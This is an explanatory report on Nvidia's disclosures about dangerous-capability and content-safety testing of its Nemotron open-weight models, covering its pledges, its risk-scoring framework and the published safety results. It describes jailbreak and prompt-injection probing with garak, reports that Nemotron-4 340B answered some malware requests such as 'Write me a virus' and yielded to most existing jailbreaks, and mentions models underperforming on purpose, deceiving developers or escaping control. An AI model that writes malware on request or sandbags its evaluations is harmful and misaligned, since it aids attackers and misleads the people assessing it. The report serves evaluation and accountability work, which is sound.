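# What Nvidia discloses about dangerous-capability testing of its Nemotron models

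## What are the Nemotron models, and what counts as testing one for dangerous capabilities?

Nemotron is a family of language models that Nvidia, the American chip company, builds and gives away. The models have "open weights", meaning that anyone can download their weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output), run them on their own machines and train them further. Nvidia defines Nemotron on its developer site as "a family of open models with open weights, training data, and recipes", and in the white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) it promised to release its training software and all the data that it has the right to redistribute.

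Several large AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. They check whether a model could give real help to someone trying to build a mass-casualty weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, and whether it could act on its own in harmful ways. They publish the results in long safety reports called system cards. Whether Nvidia publishes anything comparable for Nemotron depends on the model and on what counts as a test.

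### The family

Developers build language models in two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text and code. The resulting base model can continue a text but has had little training in following instructions. In post-training, the model learns to answer questions, use tools and refuse some requests, and it can also gain new skills. A company can skip pretraining by starting from weights that someone else has published. Nvidia has done this for some models and pretrained others itself.

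Most of the details below come from NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet last updated in August 2026. The row for Nemotron 3 Ultra follows NVIDIA's (2026) model card, a short structured document that accompanies a release. The parameter counts for Nemotron 3 Nano come from its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Details of the October 2026 release come from a news report by Dotson (2026), *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*.

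| Release | Date | Parameters (active) | Who pretrained the base model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340B | Nvidia | NVIDIA Open Model License |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | between September 2024 and November 2025 | 253B | Meta (Llama 3.1) | — |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | August 2025 | 9B and 12B | Nvidia | — |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 15 December 2025 | 31.6B (3.2B) | Nvidia | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License |
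| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 123.6B (12B) | Nvidia | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | 550B (55B) | Nvidia | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | 4.3B | Google (Gemma 3) | OpenMDW-1.1 and Google's Gemma terms |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11 August 2026 | 31.6B (3B) | Nvidia | OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 October 2026 | 120B | Nvidia | open weights; Dotson names no licence |

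Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and B stands for billion. From Nemotron 3 on, the main models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. The figure in brackets is the number used for each token. A dash means that the licence table in Nvidia's fact sheet doesn't list the model.

Nvidia made Llama-Nemotron Ultra and the other models in its line by further training Llama, Meta's open-weight family, chiefly to improve its reasoning, instead of pretraining them itself. That changed for the main text models with Nemotron Nano 2, which Nvidia describes in the model card as "trained from scratch by NVIDIA". Some other Nemotron models are still built on other companies' models. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a small model that screens the inputs and outputs of other models, is Google's Gemma 3 with additional training. Nvidia also lists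 several answer-grading Nemotron models that derive from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

A model pretrained by Nvidia may still have learned from another company's model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an Nvidia technical report, says that Qwen models wrote part of the pretraining text, including 5.4 million summaries of court cases. Any hazardous knowledge in a Nemotron model could therefore have come from training at Meta, training at Nvidia, or text generated by a third company's model.

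The Nemotron names are easy to confuse. Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, is older than Nemotron 3 and shares only a number with Nemotron 4, the coming generation whose first member, Nemotron 4 Super, Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026 for release in early 2027. "Ultra" can mean the 253B derivative of Llama or Nvidia's own 550B model. Nvidia has used "Super" for a 49B Llama derivative and for the 120B models of the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 generations. A test result for one of these models cannot substitute for a result on another with the same name. Another model, Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an 8B model for quick routing choices, was due in mid-December 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (2026).

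The licences provide limited protection against dangerous capabilities. OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation, allows commercial use and places no restrictions on a model's outputs. Content Safety is also subject to Google's list of prohibited uses, but the list cannot stop anyone who ignores it from running downloaded weights on private hardware.

### What counts as a dangerous-capability test

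The fullest common account of this testing is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers, and it drew mainly on its members' own practice. Developers usually test in three domains:

- **CBRN**, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer checks whether the model could help someone to develop or deliver one. A typical worry is a person with only basic technical training who could not manage it alone.
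- **Cyber.** The developer checks whether the model could automate sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Autonomy.** The boundaries are loosest here. The Forum means chiefly AI research and development that a model carries out by itself, and some developers also check whether a model can deceive them or undermine their control over it.

Nvidia has its own list of hazards in its Frontier AI Risk Assessment, its framework for judging risks from advanced models.

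Four methods are in common use, and they differ considerably in cost and in how strong their evidence is. The cheapest is the knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. One of the best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Its questions are proxies that test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, so a high score is a warning sign but far from proof that the model could help make a weapon.

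In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal, and the tester records whether it reaches the goal. A cyber task might be to find and exploit a flaw in a sealed-off practice network. For autonomy, developers often use SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. Agent tasks are closer to real-world action than exams are, though a practice network is usually simpler than a defended one.

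In expert red-teaming, specialists test the model by interacting with it directly. A virologist might spend hours trying to extract useful help, then judge whether the answers go beyond what a competent person could find elsewhere. This method catches things that fixed question sets miss, but its results depend heavily on who the experts are and how much time they get.

An uplift trial measures people. The developer recruits volunteers, gives some of them the model and the rest only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and has everyone attempt a harmless simulation of the dangerous steps. Uplift is the difference in success:

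uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

In an invented example, 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it. Uplift is 30% minus 20%, or 10 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is also about 10 points, so the trial is too small to tell a real effect from chance. Uplift trials are slow and expensive because a clear answer requires many people and a simulation that resembles the real task without teaching volunteers how to do it.

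Few developers would run all of these tests on every model, and the Frontier Model Forum does not suggest that they should. It describes a rough sequence that can begin with a relative assessment, which compares the new model with an earlier one already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer may not need to test further. Otherwise, the developer looks for bottlenecks, which are skills such as laboratory technique that a novice would need to succeed, and tests whether the model supplies them. Simulating the whole attack becomes the natural next step only when no bottleneck remains.

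This sequence requires fairly little of a company in Nvidia's position. Its engineers claim that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is about as accurate as other open models such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and the Forum says a relative assessment is usually enough for models behind the frontier. That could be a page comparing the model's scores with those of a suitable reference model. For a publisher of open weights, the reference model has to be one that was acceptable without safeguards, because anyone who downloads the new model can leave its safeguards out. The publisher therefore cannot argue that a new model is acceptable because it is about as capable as an older one that specific safeguards made safe and will have the same safeguards.

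Ordinary benchmark scores are not a dangerous-capability test by themselves. In its card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA reports 87.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 71.9 on SWE-bench Verified. Both benchmarks are on the Forum's list of tools for relative assessments, so an outsider could use the scores as a starting point for one. But in a product comparison, buyers use the scores to judge how good the model is. The scores become evidence about danger when someone ties them to a threat, for example by arguing that a model below a certain level could not get a novice past a particular obstacle.

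### Why a refusal rate answers a different question

Developers also run content-safety tests, which measure how often a model produces disallowed text or refuses a harmful request. These tests are useful to a company that wants to offer customers a chatbot. They are easy to mistake for dangerous-capability tests because the prompts can look the same.

Two hypothetical models are each asked 100 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, about the practical difficulties of growing a dangerous virus. Both refuse 98 of them. In a content-safety test, both earn an excellent refusal rate of 98%. If a careless tester grades the same transcripts as a knowledge exam and counts refusals as wrong answers, neither model can score above 2%, and both look ignorant. Then someone downloads the weights, trains the refusals away and asks the questions again. One model gets 80 right and the other gets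 26, roughly what guessing would produce. The first model could contribute far more to a weapons project, but the refusal rates didn't show this difference.

The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to confirm that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than a refusal to engage or deliberate underperformance by the model.

Refusals matter for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where it can also add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. With open weights, the company loses those controls and can't recall copies of the model, so the capability that remains without refusals is what matters. The effort needed to remove refusals varies by model, but a determined user of Nemotron 3 Ultra might not need to remove any. Nvidia published the base model alongside the finished one, and its engineers used reinforcement learning with safety exercises only in post-training. Someone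 can redo the post-training from the base model, using Nvidia's published data and recipes, and leave those exercises out.

### Tested, reported, or neither

A developer can test a model and publish the result, test it and withhold the result, or not test it at all. If a model card contains no CBRN result, readers cannot tell from the card whether the developer ran a test. The developer might have withheld a result because it would show attackers where the model is strong, or because the score was low and did not seem worth reporting. It might also have skipped the test because it judged the model too weak to need one. Unless the developer discloses that it skipped a test or withheld a result, public documents can establish only that it tested and reported.

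Developers also report tests in varying detail. A company that says only that it "evaluated the model for CBRN risk" discloses that a test took place but not the result. Outsiders can weigh a result only if the developer names the benchmark or task and the version of the model, explains how the testers handled refusals, and gives some point of comparison. Along with Nemotron 4, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a framework businesses can use to assess the risks of the models they use, but releasing a testing framework does not provide a test result for any Nemotron model.

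Omissions from Nvidia's pages are especially hard to interpret because the company spreads information about a single model over technical reports, model cards on several websites, and sub-cards on bias, explainability, privacy and safety, and these do not always agree. For example, Nvidia acknowledges that its pages for Nemotron Parse, a document-reading model, name three different licences, two of them within one model card. If one page doesn't mention biology, that is very weak evidence that Nvidia didn't test the model for biological risks.

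Below, "no result found" means that the document was read in full and contains no results from dangerous-capability tests. Nvidia may still have run tests that the document doesn't report.

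## What has Nvidia promised to test and publish?

A missing test result matters more if Nvidia had promised to run the test or publish the outcome. Nvidia has signed three voluntary pledges on advanced AI since 2023, and its Frontier AI Risk Assessment describes how it judges its own models. The promises about dangerous capabilities apply mainly to "frontier" models, so their scope depends largely on how that word is defined.

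### The three pledges

The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023. It convened more companies that September, according to a White House fact sheet reposted by Longterm Wiki, and Nvidia signed with this later group. The July signatories had promised to red-team their models before release for dangers including biological and cyber misuse, and to publish reports on the models' capabilities and limitations. Their promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

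Whether the pledge covers any Nemotron model depends on how the text Nvidia signed sets this limit. If the limit stayed at the level of GPT-4, the strongest Nemotron models of 2026 are above it. If it rises with the industry, Nvidia would have to test or report on a model only if that model led the whole field. If it is set at each company's own best model, the pledge would cover every new flagship.

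The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul in May 2024, but Nvidia was not an original signatory. The UK government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. Signatories promise to publish safety frameworks that explain how they will assess the risks of their general AI models and when they might not deploy one. The frameworks had to be "focused on severe risks", according to Longterm Wiki, and were due by the AI summit in France in February 2025, only days after Nvidia joined.

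The Seoul signatories mainly promised to publish their method. They also promised some transparency about how they carry it out, except where information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but a company can keep that promise without publishing a score for each model.

Nvidia's newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed it on 29 September 2026 alongside President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page agreement covers companies that develop and deploy frontier models and is not legally binding, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

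The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the wording of the four layers of control that each company accepts:

- Internal controls "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". The named areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
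- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

None of the four layers requires companies to publish. The auditors report to the board committee, so a company could run a full set of weapons tests and comply with the accord without showing the results to any outsider except its auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes them as conceding that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Londono's (2026) *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is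 an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but found that it left other questions open.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Nvidia also attended a White House meeting in August 2026 about rules for frontier models. Attending doesn't show that Nvidia signed anything, and if it agreed to anything there, the public can't check it.

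### How Nvidia sorts its models by risk

Nvidia makes its most detailed promises in its own framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a procedure for all of the company's AI products, from cameras that count stock in shops to general-purpose models. The framework is headed "Applicable from August 2025", but the newest dated works in its footnotes are from 2024, and Nvidia may have drafted much of it around the February 2025 deadline. Nvidia promises to review the framework regularly. Only one edition appears to be online, and it predates every Nemotron 3 model.

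Nvidia does a preliminary risk assessment while designing a product. It scores the product from 1 to 5 on three criteria: what it is for, what it can do, and how independently it acts. The highest score becomes the model risk level, from MR1 to MR5, which determines who has to approve the product.

| Level | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, or no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, machine translation | Access through an API | Engineers document evaluation results |
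| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document evaluation results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document results and mitigations, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, or a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by a business unit leader |
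| MR5 | — | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee |

In the detailed risk assessment, the team specifies the use case, identifies hazards, scores the risk of each one, applies mitigations and then estimates the remaining risk. It repeats the assessment when, for example, someone significantly modifies a component, operating conditions change, or a severe or frequent hazard occurs.

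How much risk a team can mitigate depends on how Nvidia releases the product. Nvidia doesn't count a downloadable model file as a "system", because it is only code and learned parameters, so the controls have to go into the model and its training data. When Nvidia hosts a model on its own website, it can also record use, limit the rate of requests and restrict inputs and outputs. The same Nemotron model can be available in both forms. Simkin and colleagues concede that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" once people can download a model.

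A similar problem arises with lowering a model's level. Normal safeguards don't reduce the level, but restrictions on use can. Nvidia can move a model from MR5 to MR4 if it evaluates the model under well-defined conditions and then uses technical controls to confine it to those conditions. It can't confine open weights running on someone else's computer, so a general-purpose Nemotron model that starts at MR5 should stay there if Nvidia follows its own rules.

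### Scoring Nemotron 3 Ultra

Simkin and colleagues don't work through a score for any Nemotron model, but anyone can apply the table to Nemotron 3 Ultra, the 550B model from June 2026. The score depends heavily on which cells the assessor picks.

| Criterion | Most lenient reading | Strictest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | No intended industry: MR1 | No intended industry: MR1 |
| Capabilities | Text generation: MR2 | Wide variety of undefined capabilities: MR5 |
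| Autonomy | Access through an API: MR1 | Autonomous agent without user approval: MR5 |
| Overall level | MR2 | MR5 |

The lenient reading is hard to defend. Ultra can answer graduate-level science questions, repair software and use tools, so "text generation" describes little more than the form of its output. Its wide variety of distinct capabilities makes it at least MR4. The case for MR5 is even stronger, because nobody can list in advance what people will do with a general model they are free to retrain. On autonomy, the weights alone aren't an agent, but a downstream developer can use them to build one that acts without human approval.

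At MR5, Ultra would need a detailed assessment and the consent of an independent committee. It still might not be a frontier model as Nvidia defines one. The executive summary reserves the term for a general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". As a condition, that is

capability of the new model > capability of the best existing model

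A model that only equals the best one, or comes a close second, doesn't meet this condition, however dangerous it is. The British government's paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which Simkin and colleagues cite, has a very similar definition but also counts models that match the most advanced ones. Nvidia's engineers say Ultra is about as accurate as other open models, so by their own account it doesn't exceed all existing models.

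This matters more for open weights because a developer can keep safeguards in place only on a model that stays on its own servers. Suppose the best existing model is closed in this way and gives novices an uplift of 30 percentage points on some weapons-related task, while a new open model gives 28. Nvidia's definition leaves out the new model, even though it could add more danger than the best one.

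The definition is also vague about what "exceeds" means for a model that leads in one skill and trails in others. For example, if a model were the world's best at finding software flaws but mediocre at biology, an assessor could reasonably decide either way on whether it is a frontier model.

Elsewhere in the same document, Simkin and colleagues define "frontier models" more broadly. They refer to MR5 as the threshold and base it on undefined capabilities or high autonomy, so a model can reach it without beating any rival. By this definition, Ultra is probably a frontier model. The framework doesn't reconcile the two definitions. For frontier models, Nvidia promises to stress-test against "extreme but plausible scenarios". If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, Nvidia will initially limit access to its weights to essential personnel. It will also restrict unsafeguarded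 fine-tuning of frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its fine-tuning tool. Under the narrow definition, Ultra could go through committee approval without any of these steps.

Simkin and colleagues also write that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". That was the position in August 2025, so it doesn't show whether models Nvidia released later are frontier models. Nvidia now describes Ultra as "frontier-scale", and in its December 2026 announcement it claimed "frontier accuracy" for Nemotron 4 Super on agentic tasks. Nvidia could use both phrases and still hold that it has no frontier models in the narrow sense, because neither phrase means that a model exceeds every existing one.

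Huang's signature on the White House accord is harder to reconcile with that position. If the accord's signatories use "frontier" as narrowly as Nvidia's framework does, the accord may cover nothing that Nvidia makes today. If they use it more broadly, Nvidia has committed to controls, an outside audit and a board committee for models like Ultra. The framework provides for a committee but not an outside auditor, so Nvidia would need to add one to comply.

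### The case for judging by use instead of compute

Several AI laws and policies single out models by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Simkin and colleagues call their three criteria "a more effective proxy for risk". Their example is object detection, where risk depends on differences that training compute doesn't measure. Software that monitors stock in a shop is fairly low risk, but the same type of model is a higher risk when used to identify surgical instruments, because its mistakes can injure patients. Giving the shop's system full autonomy would also raise its risk.

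This is a good argument for narrow products, which make up much of what Nvidia ships. Compute also has a weakness they don't discuss. A model can gain skills using few operations by training on text from a stronger model, so a low operation count doesn't necessarily mean a weak model.

But judging by use works only if the developer knows the use. Whoever downloads general-purpose open weights decides how to use them, and Nvidia's table puts "no intended industry" in the lowest category, next to retail and entertainment. Ultra would score MR1 on that criterion because it could serve any purpose. Its level then depends entirely on the capability and autonomy columns, where the assessor has the most discretion. An operation count is a crude measure, but two assessors with the same training records should get the same number. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge "known challenges around reliability"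 in their method. Nvidia could use both, with compute as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

### Scoring a weapons hazard

The framework lists four hazards that frontier models in particular may present: cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, and discrimination at scale. It does not list loss of control, or a model's ability to act autonomously in harmful ways. Nvidia treats autonomy as a product feature that raises the product's risk level and that engineers can restrict, for instance by preventing a model from setting its own sub-goals. Restricting autonomy in this way does not test whether the model could escape the restrictions. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities, lists twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eight of them cover loss of control, automated AI research or something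 similar.

For each hazard, Nvidia calculates a score between 1 and 64:

risk = likelihood × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
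| Predictability | localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Consider the hazard that a novice uses an open model to make and release a biological weapon. An assessor would probably call the likelihood very low, which gives 1. Deaths are permanent, so duration is 2. Suppose that the assessor chooses the harshest values for everything else: instantaneous onset, no way for Nvidia to detect what happens on a private machine, and no way to predict who will do it or where. The score is

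1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16

That is a quarter of the maximum, and no hazard of very low likelihood can score higher. A model that often invents legal citations ranks well above the biological attack. Its likelihood is high (4), each error is transient (0.5) and instantaneous (2), and the errors are hard to detect (1) and random (2), which gives 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 30.

This is because the formula has no term for the number of people harmed. The framework calls the sum of duration and speed of onset "severity", so an attack that killed ten people would score the same as one that killed a million, other things being equal. Most ways of assessing catastrophic risk multiply probability by harm, so a very large harm can offset a small probability. In Nvidia's formula, a small probability lowers the score, and the number of people harmed can't raise it.

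Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact number for a single risk "does not provide much insight" and that the scores are useful for comparing risks across models and types. But the formula gets the comparison between the citations and the weapon wrong. A better defence is that the scale of harm enters through the MR level, which they say correlates with the maximum harm Nvidia will permit. They give no figure for that maximum, so an outsider can't tell what score would stop a release.

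The framework's one filled-in example gives a model that can spread disinformation an initial score of 49, which the formula can't produce, and a score of 5 after mitigation. The formula multiplies likelihood, a whole number from 1 to 4, by two brackets, each of which can equal only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. The highest possible score is therefore 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the next highest is 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

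The 49 may be a slip for 48, which fits the rest of the example. A hazard with high likelihood, permanent duration, instantaneous onset, latent faults and uniform predictability scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. Nvidia then blocks toxic prompts to reduce likelihood, limits the rate of requests to slow the onset, and adds an invisible watermark to make the output easier to detect. If these measures bring likelihood down to very low, onset to gradual and detectability to "hard to detect", the score falls to 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5.

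The error matters little, but the example shows how much of the reduction depends on hosting. Someone running downloaded weights can omit the prompt filter and the rate limit, and usually the watermark too if the software adds it while generating text. Without these controls, the score goes back to 48.

### The tests Nvidia names

Nvidia's broadest promise about testing is that it is "committed to conducting comprehensive testing to identify our model susceptibilities related to systemic risks". It aims to find and reduce such risks before public deployment. The named tests are less comprehensive. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that few public benchmarks measure frontier risks directly, and several of those they list were designed for other purposes.

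WMDP is the only named benchmark that already tests knowledge close to weapons and cyberattacks, although Nvidia introduces the list it appears in as tests for manipulation and discrimination. On the same list, TruthfulQA, FEVER and GLUE are meant to catch false or misleading content, and BBQ and BOLD to catch biased language. MBPP, which tests whether a model can write code, would have to be adapted to look for malicious code. MoleculeNet "could be repurposed" to test whether a model can generate toxic compounds. ARC, a set of reasoning problems, could be adapted to find abilities that the developers did not intend. The framework only suggests these adaptations and gives no date or team for making them.

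Simkin and colleagues describe AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, as covering fairness, robustness, compliance with ethical guidelines and resistance to hostile inputs. It is therefore mainly a content-safety test and can't measure dangerous capabilities.

The same limitation applies to garak, the vulnerability scanner that Nvidia runs and supports as a public project. It tries a large collection of known attacks on a language model and reports which ones work. Nvidia calls it a "highest-priority assessment of models before release", so garak is the test Nvidia commits to most firmly. A high success rate shows that the model is easy to manipulate, but not whether it has any dangerous knowledge.

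Expert red-teaming could fill this gap, but Nvidia describes a red team that tries to make the model produce "harmful, biased, or disallowed outputs" and probes each safeguard for weaknesses. That is closer to a content-safety test than a dangerous-capability test. The description includes no comparison with what an attacker could find elsewhere, and the framework contains no uplift trial and no agent task that measures hacking skill.

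METR looked for nine common elements in the published frameworks and found four of them missing from Nvidia's: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and a schedule for evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

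Of the details Nvidia leaves out, the conditions for halting deployment matter most for its promises, because the Seoul signatories promised to explain when they might not deploy a model. An MR5 model needs approval from a committee, which can refuse. Nvidia also mentions mechanisms for pausing development and, as a last resort, withdrawing a model from the market or deleting it. But it doesn't say what test result would lead the committee to refuse, and withdrawing a model has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

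### Where the results should appear

Nvidia comes closest to promising to publish in the executive summary of the framework, where Simkin and colleagues write that "all relevant data from the risk evaluation process" goes into its model cards. They suggest quick assessments at 50% confidence while a model is changing rapidly, and assessments at 95% to 99% confidence for data in the card. In cases of severe risk, Nvidia could also warn other developers through its security bulletin.

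This promise isn't limited to frontier models, so it applies to Nemotron however Nvidia defines "frontier." It lets Nvidia decide what is relevant and doesn't require the company to list the tests it ran or explain why it skipped others. Still, if Nvidia ran WMDP on a Nemotron model as part of a risk evaluation, it would be hard to call the score irrelevant, and readers should expect to find it in the model card.

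## What did Nvidia report for Nemotron-4 340B and the Llama-Nemotron models?

Nvidia promised in August 2025 to put risk data in its model cards. By then it had released Nemotron-4 340B and the Llama-Nemotron models, and it released Nemotron Nano 2 that same month. Nvidia reported the most about safety for the oldest of these, Nemotron-4 340B, for which it described three kinds of safety test. Its paper on the Llama-Nemotron models contains no safety results, and neither does its main evaluation of Nano 2.

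Nvidia gave no CBRN, cyber or autonomy result for any of these models where it reported their scores. The closest thing to one was a short note on how the 340B model responded to requests for malware.

| Release | Content-safety tests | Safety figure in the text | Safety examples in fine-tuning data | CBRN, cyber or autonomy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (June 2024) | Aegis, garak, human red-teaming | Jailbreak pass rate below 30% | No count given | No result found |
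| Llama-Nemotron (2025) | None reported | — | 31,426 of 33 million | No result found |
| Nemotron Nano 2 (August 2025) | None in the main evaluation | — | About 2,000 of 11.5 million | None in the main evaluation |

### The Aegis test of the 340B model

Nvidia built Nemotron-4 340B largely to write training data for other models, and pretrained it on up to 6,144 of its H100 chips. It released a base model, an Instruct model that follows instructions, and a Reward model that scores the quality of answers. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) claims "extensive safety evaluation", describes it in about two pages, and defines the safety categories in an appendix.

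Most of the detail concerns Aegis, Nvidia's own content-safety benchmark. It consists of a set of prompts and dialogues with human labels, and a group of classifier models that judge whether a response is safe. The engineers put the test prompts to Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct and to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had released with open weights. An Aegis classifier then labelled each response and assigned the unsafe ones to a category. They define the score as

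unsafe response rate = unsafe responses ÷ all responses

The 12 categories are hate, sexual content, violence, suicide and self-harm, threats, sexual content involving minors, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, criminal planning, personal information, harassment and profanity. The engineers also give the number as 13, probably because they count "Needs Caution", a label for ambiguous cases that a developer can treat as either safe or unsafe. Nvidia later expanded the scheme, and the card for one of its newer content-safety classifiers, a Llama-based 8B model, lists 23 unsafe categories. Nvidia trained that classifier on about 30,000 prompts and responses.

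Only one of the original categories, "Guns and Illegal Weapons," explicitly covers any CBRN weapons. It includes help with making or using biological agents and chemical weapons, along with ordinary firearms and explosives, but doesn't mention nuclear or radiological weapons. No category is specifically for malware or hacking, which would presumably fall under criminal planning with arson and theft. There is also no category for autonomous action, since the test examines only text.

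Nvidia plots the percentages in a chart and describes them in the text. It calls the 340B model's unsafe response rate "very low" and comparable overall to that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. It found negligible rates in seven categories, including violence, threats and personal information. The model gave some unsafe responses about criminal planning and regulated substances, which Nvidia planned to address in later updates. The text doesn't mention the weapons category.

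They also don't give the number of prompts, which matters when rates are low. If a model gives no unsafe responses to n prompts, its true rate of unsafe responses could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts, but if only 30 of those prompts concern weapons, the upper limit for weapons requests is about 10%.

In a footnote, the engineers acknowledge that the classifier also produces false positives and false negatives, and they leave a check against human labels to future work. A more basic limitation is that the classifier checks only whether a response breaks a content policy, so instructions for making a nerve agent would count as unsafe whether or not they worked.

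### What the garak scan found

The second tool was garak, Nvidia's vulnerability scanner. The engineers scanned the 340B model at several stages of development, and they list ten types of probe:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and automatic red-teaming, in which software generates the attacks
- prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the model's input
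- toxic continuation and content filtering
- training data replay and membership inference, which are ways of finding out what a model learned from
- chat exfiltration, which is the leaking of a conversation
- code generation and adversarial hallucination

Nvidia summarises the garak results as "nominal to good performance", adds three warnings, and publishes no scores by type. A full garak report can be quite informative because it records which attacks worked and how often.

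The first warning concerns malware. The model blocked some requests for help with building it, but responded to others, including "Write me a virus" and some requests for components, such as how to disable antivirus software. Nvidia's engineers add that there was "no assessment of whether the code it produced actually performs the requested functions", so they measured the model's compliance but not its capability. The model solved 73.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, so some of its simpler malicious code might well have run, but this is far from showing that it could help with a serious cyberattack.

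The engineers also found that the model confidently gave wrong answers to impossible logic problems and denied that some prime numbers were prime. Finally, they warned that the model was "susceptible to existing jailbreaks", with a pass rate below 30%. In garak, a pass normally means that the model withstood the attack. If it means that here, which would fit the warning, more than 70% of the attempts succeeded.

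It isn't clear which version of the model these findings describe. The malware and jailbreak warnings refer to "Nemotron-4 340B Chat", but Nvidia released an Instruct model and elsewhere uses "Chat" for an intermediate version. The released model may have done better or worse.

### Human red-teaming and the model card

Nvidia's third method was "Human Content Red Teaming", in which people interacted with the model and judged its responses. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes it in one sentence and does not give the number of testers, their expertise or any findings. A separate human evaluation measured helpfulness and truthfulness, and only four of its 136 prompts were in the category that included adversarial ones.

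The Reward model also scored 91.5 in the safety category of RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. The best model in the comparison, from Cohere, scored 92.7. The Reward model's score helps in deciding whether to use it to train other models, but it doesn't measure what the Instruct model would write.

Most people who download a model probably see its card and never open the technical report. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct* card lists the three safety methods without results, though it gives scores for nine ordinary benchmarks. It also leaves out the malware and jailbreak warnings. Its "Limitations" section covers toxic language, bias and inaccurate answers. The safety sub-card of NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Base* has fields for the model's applications, life-critical uses, use restrictions and data access rules, but none for test scores.

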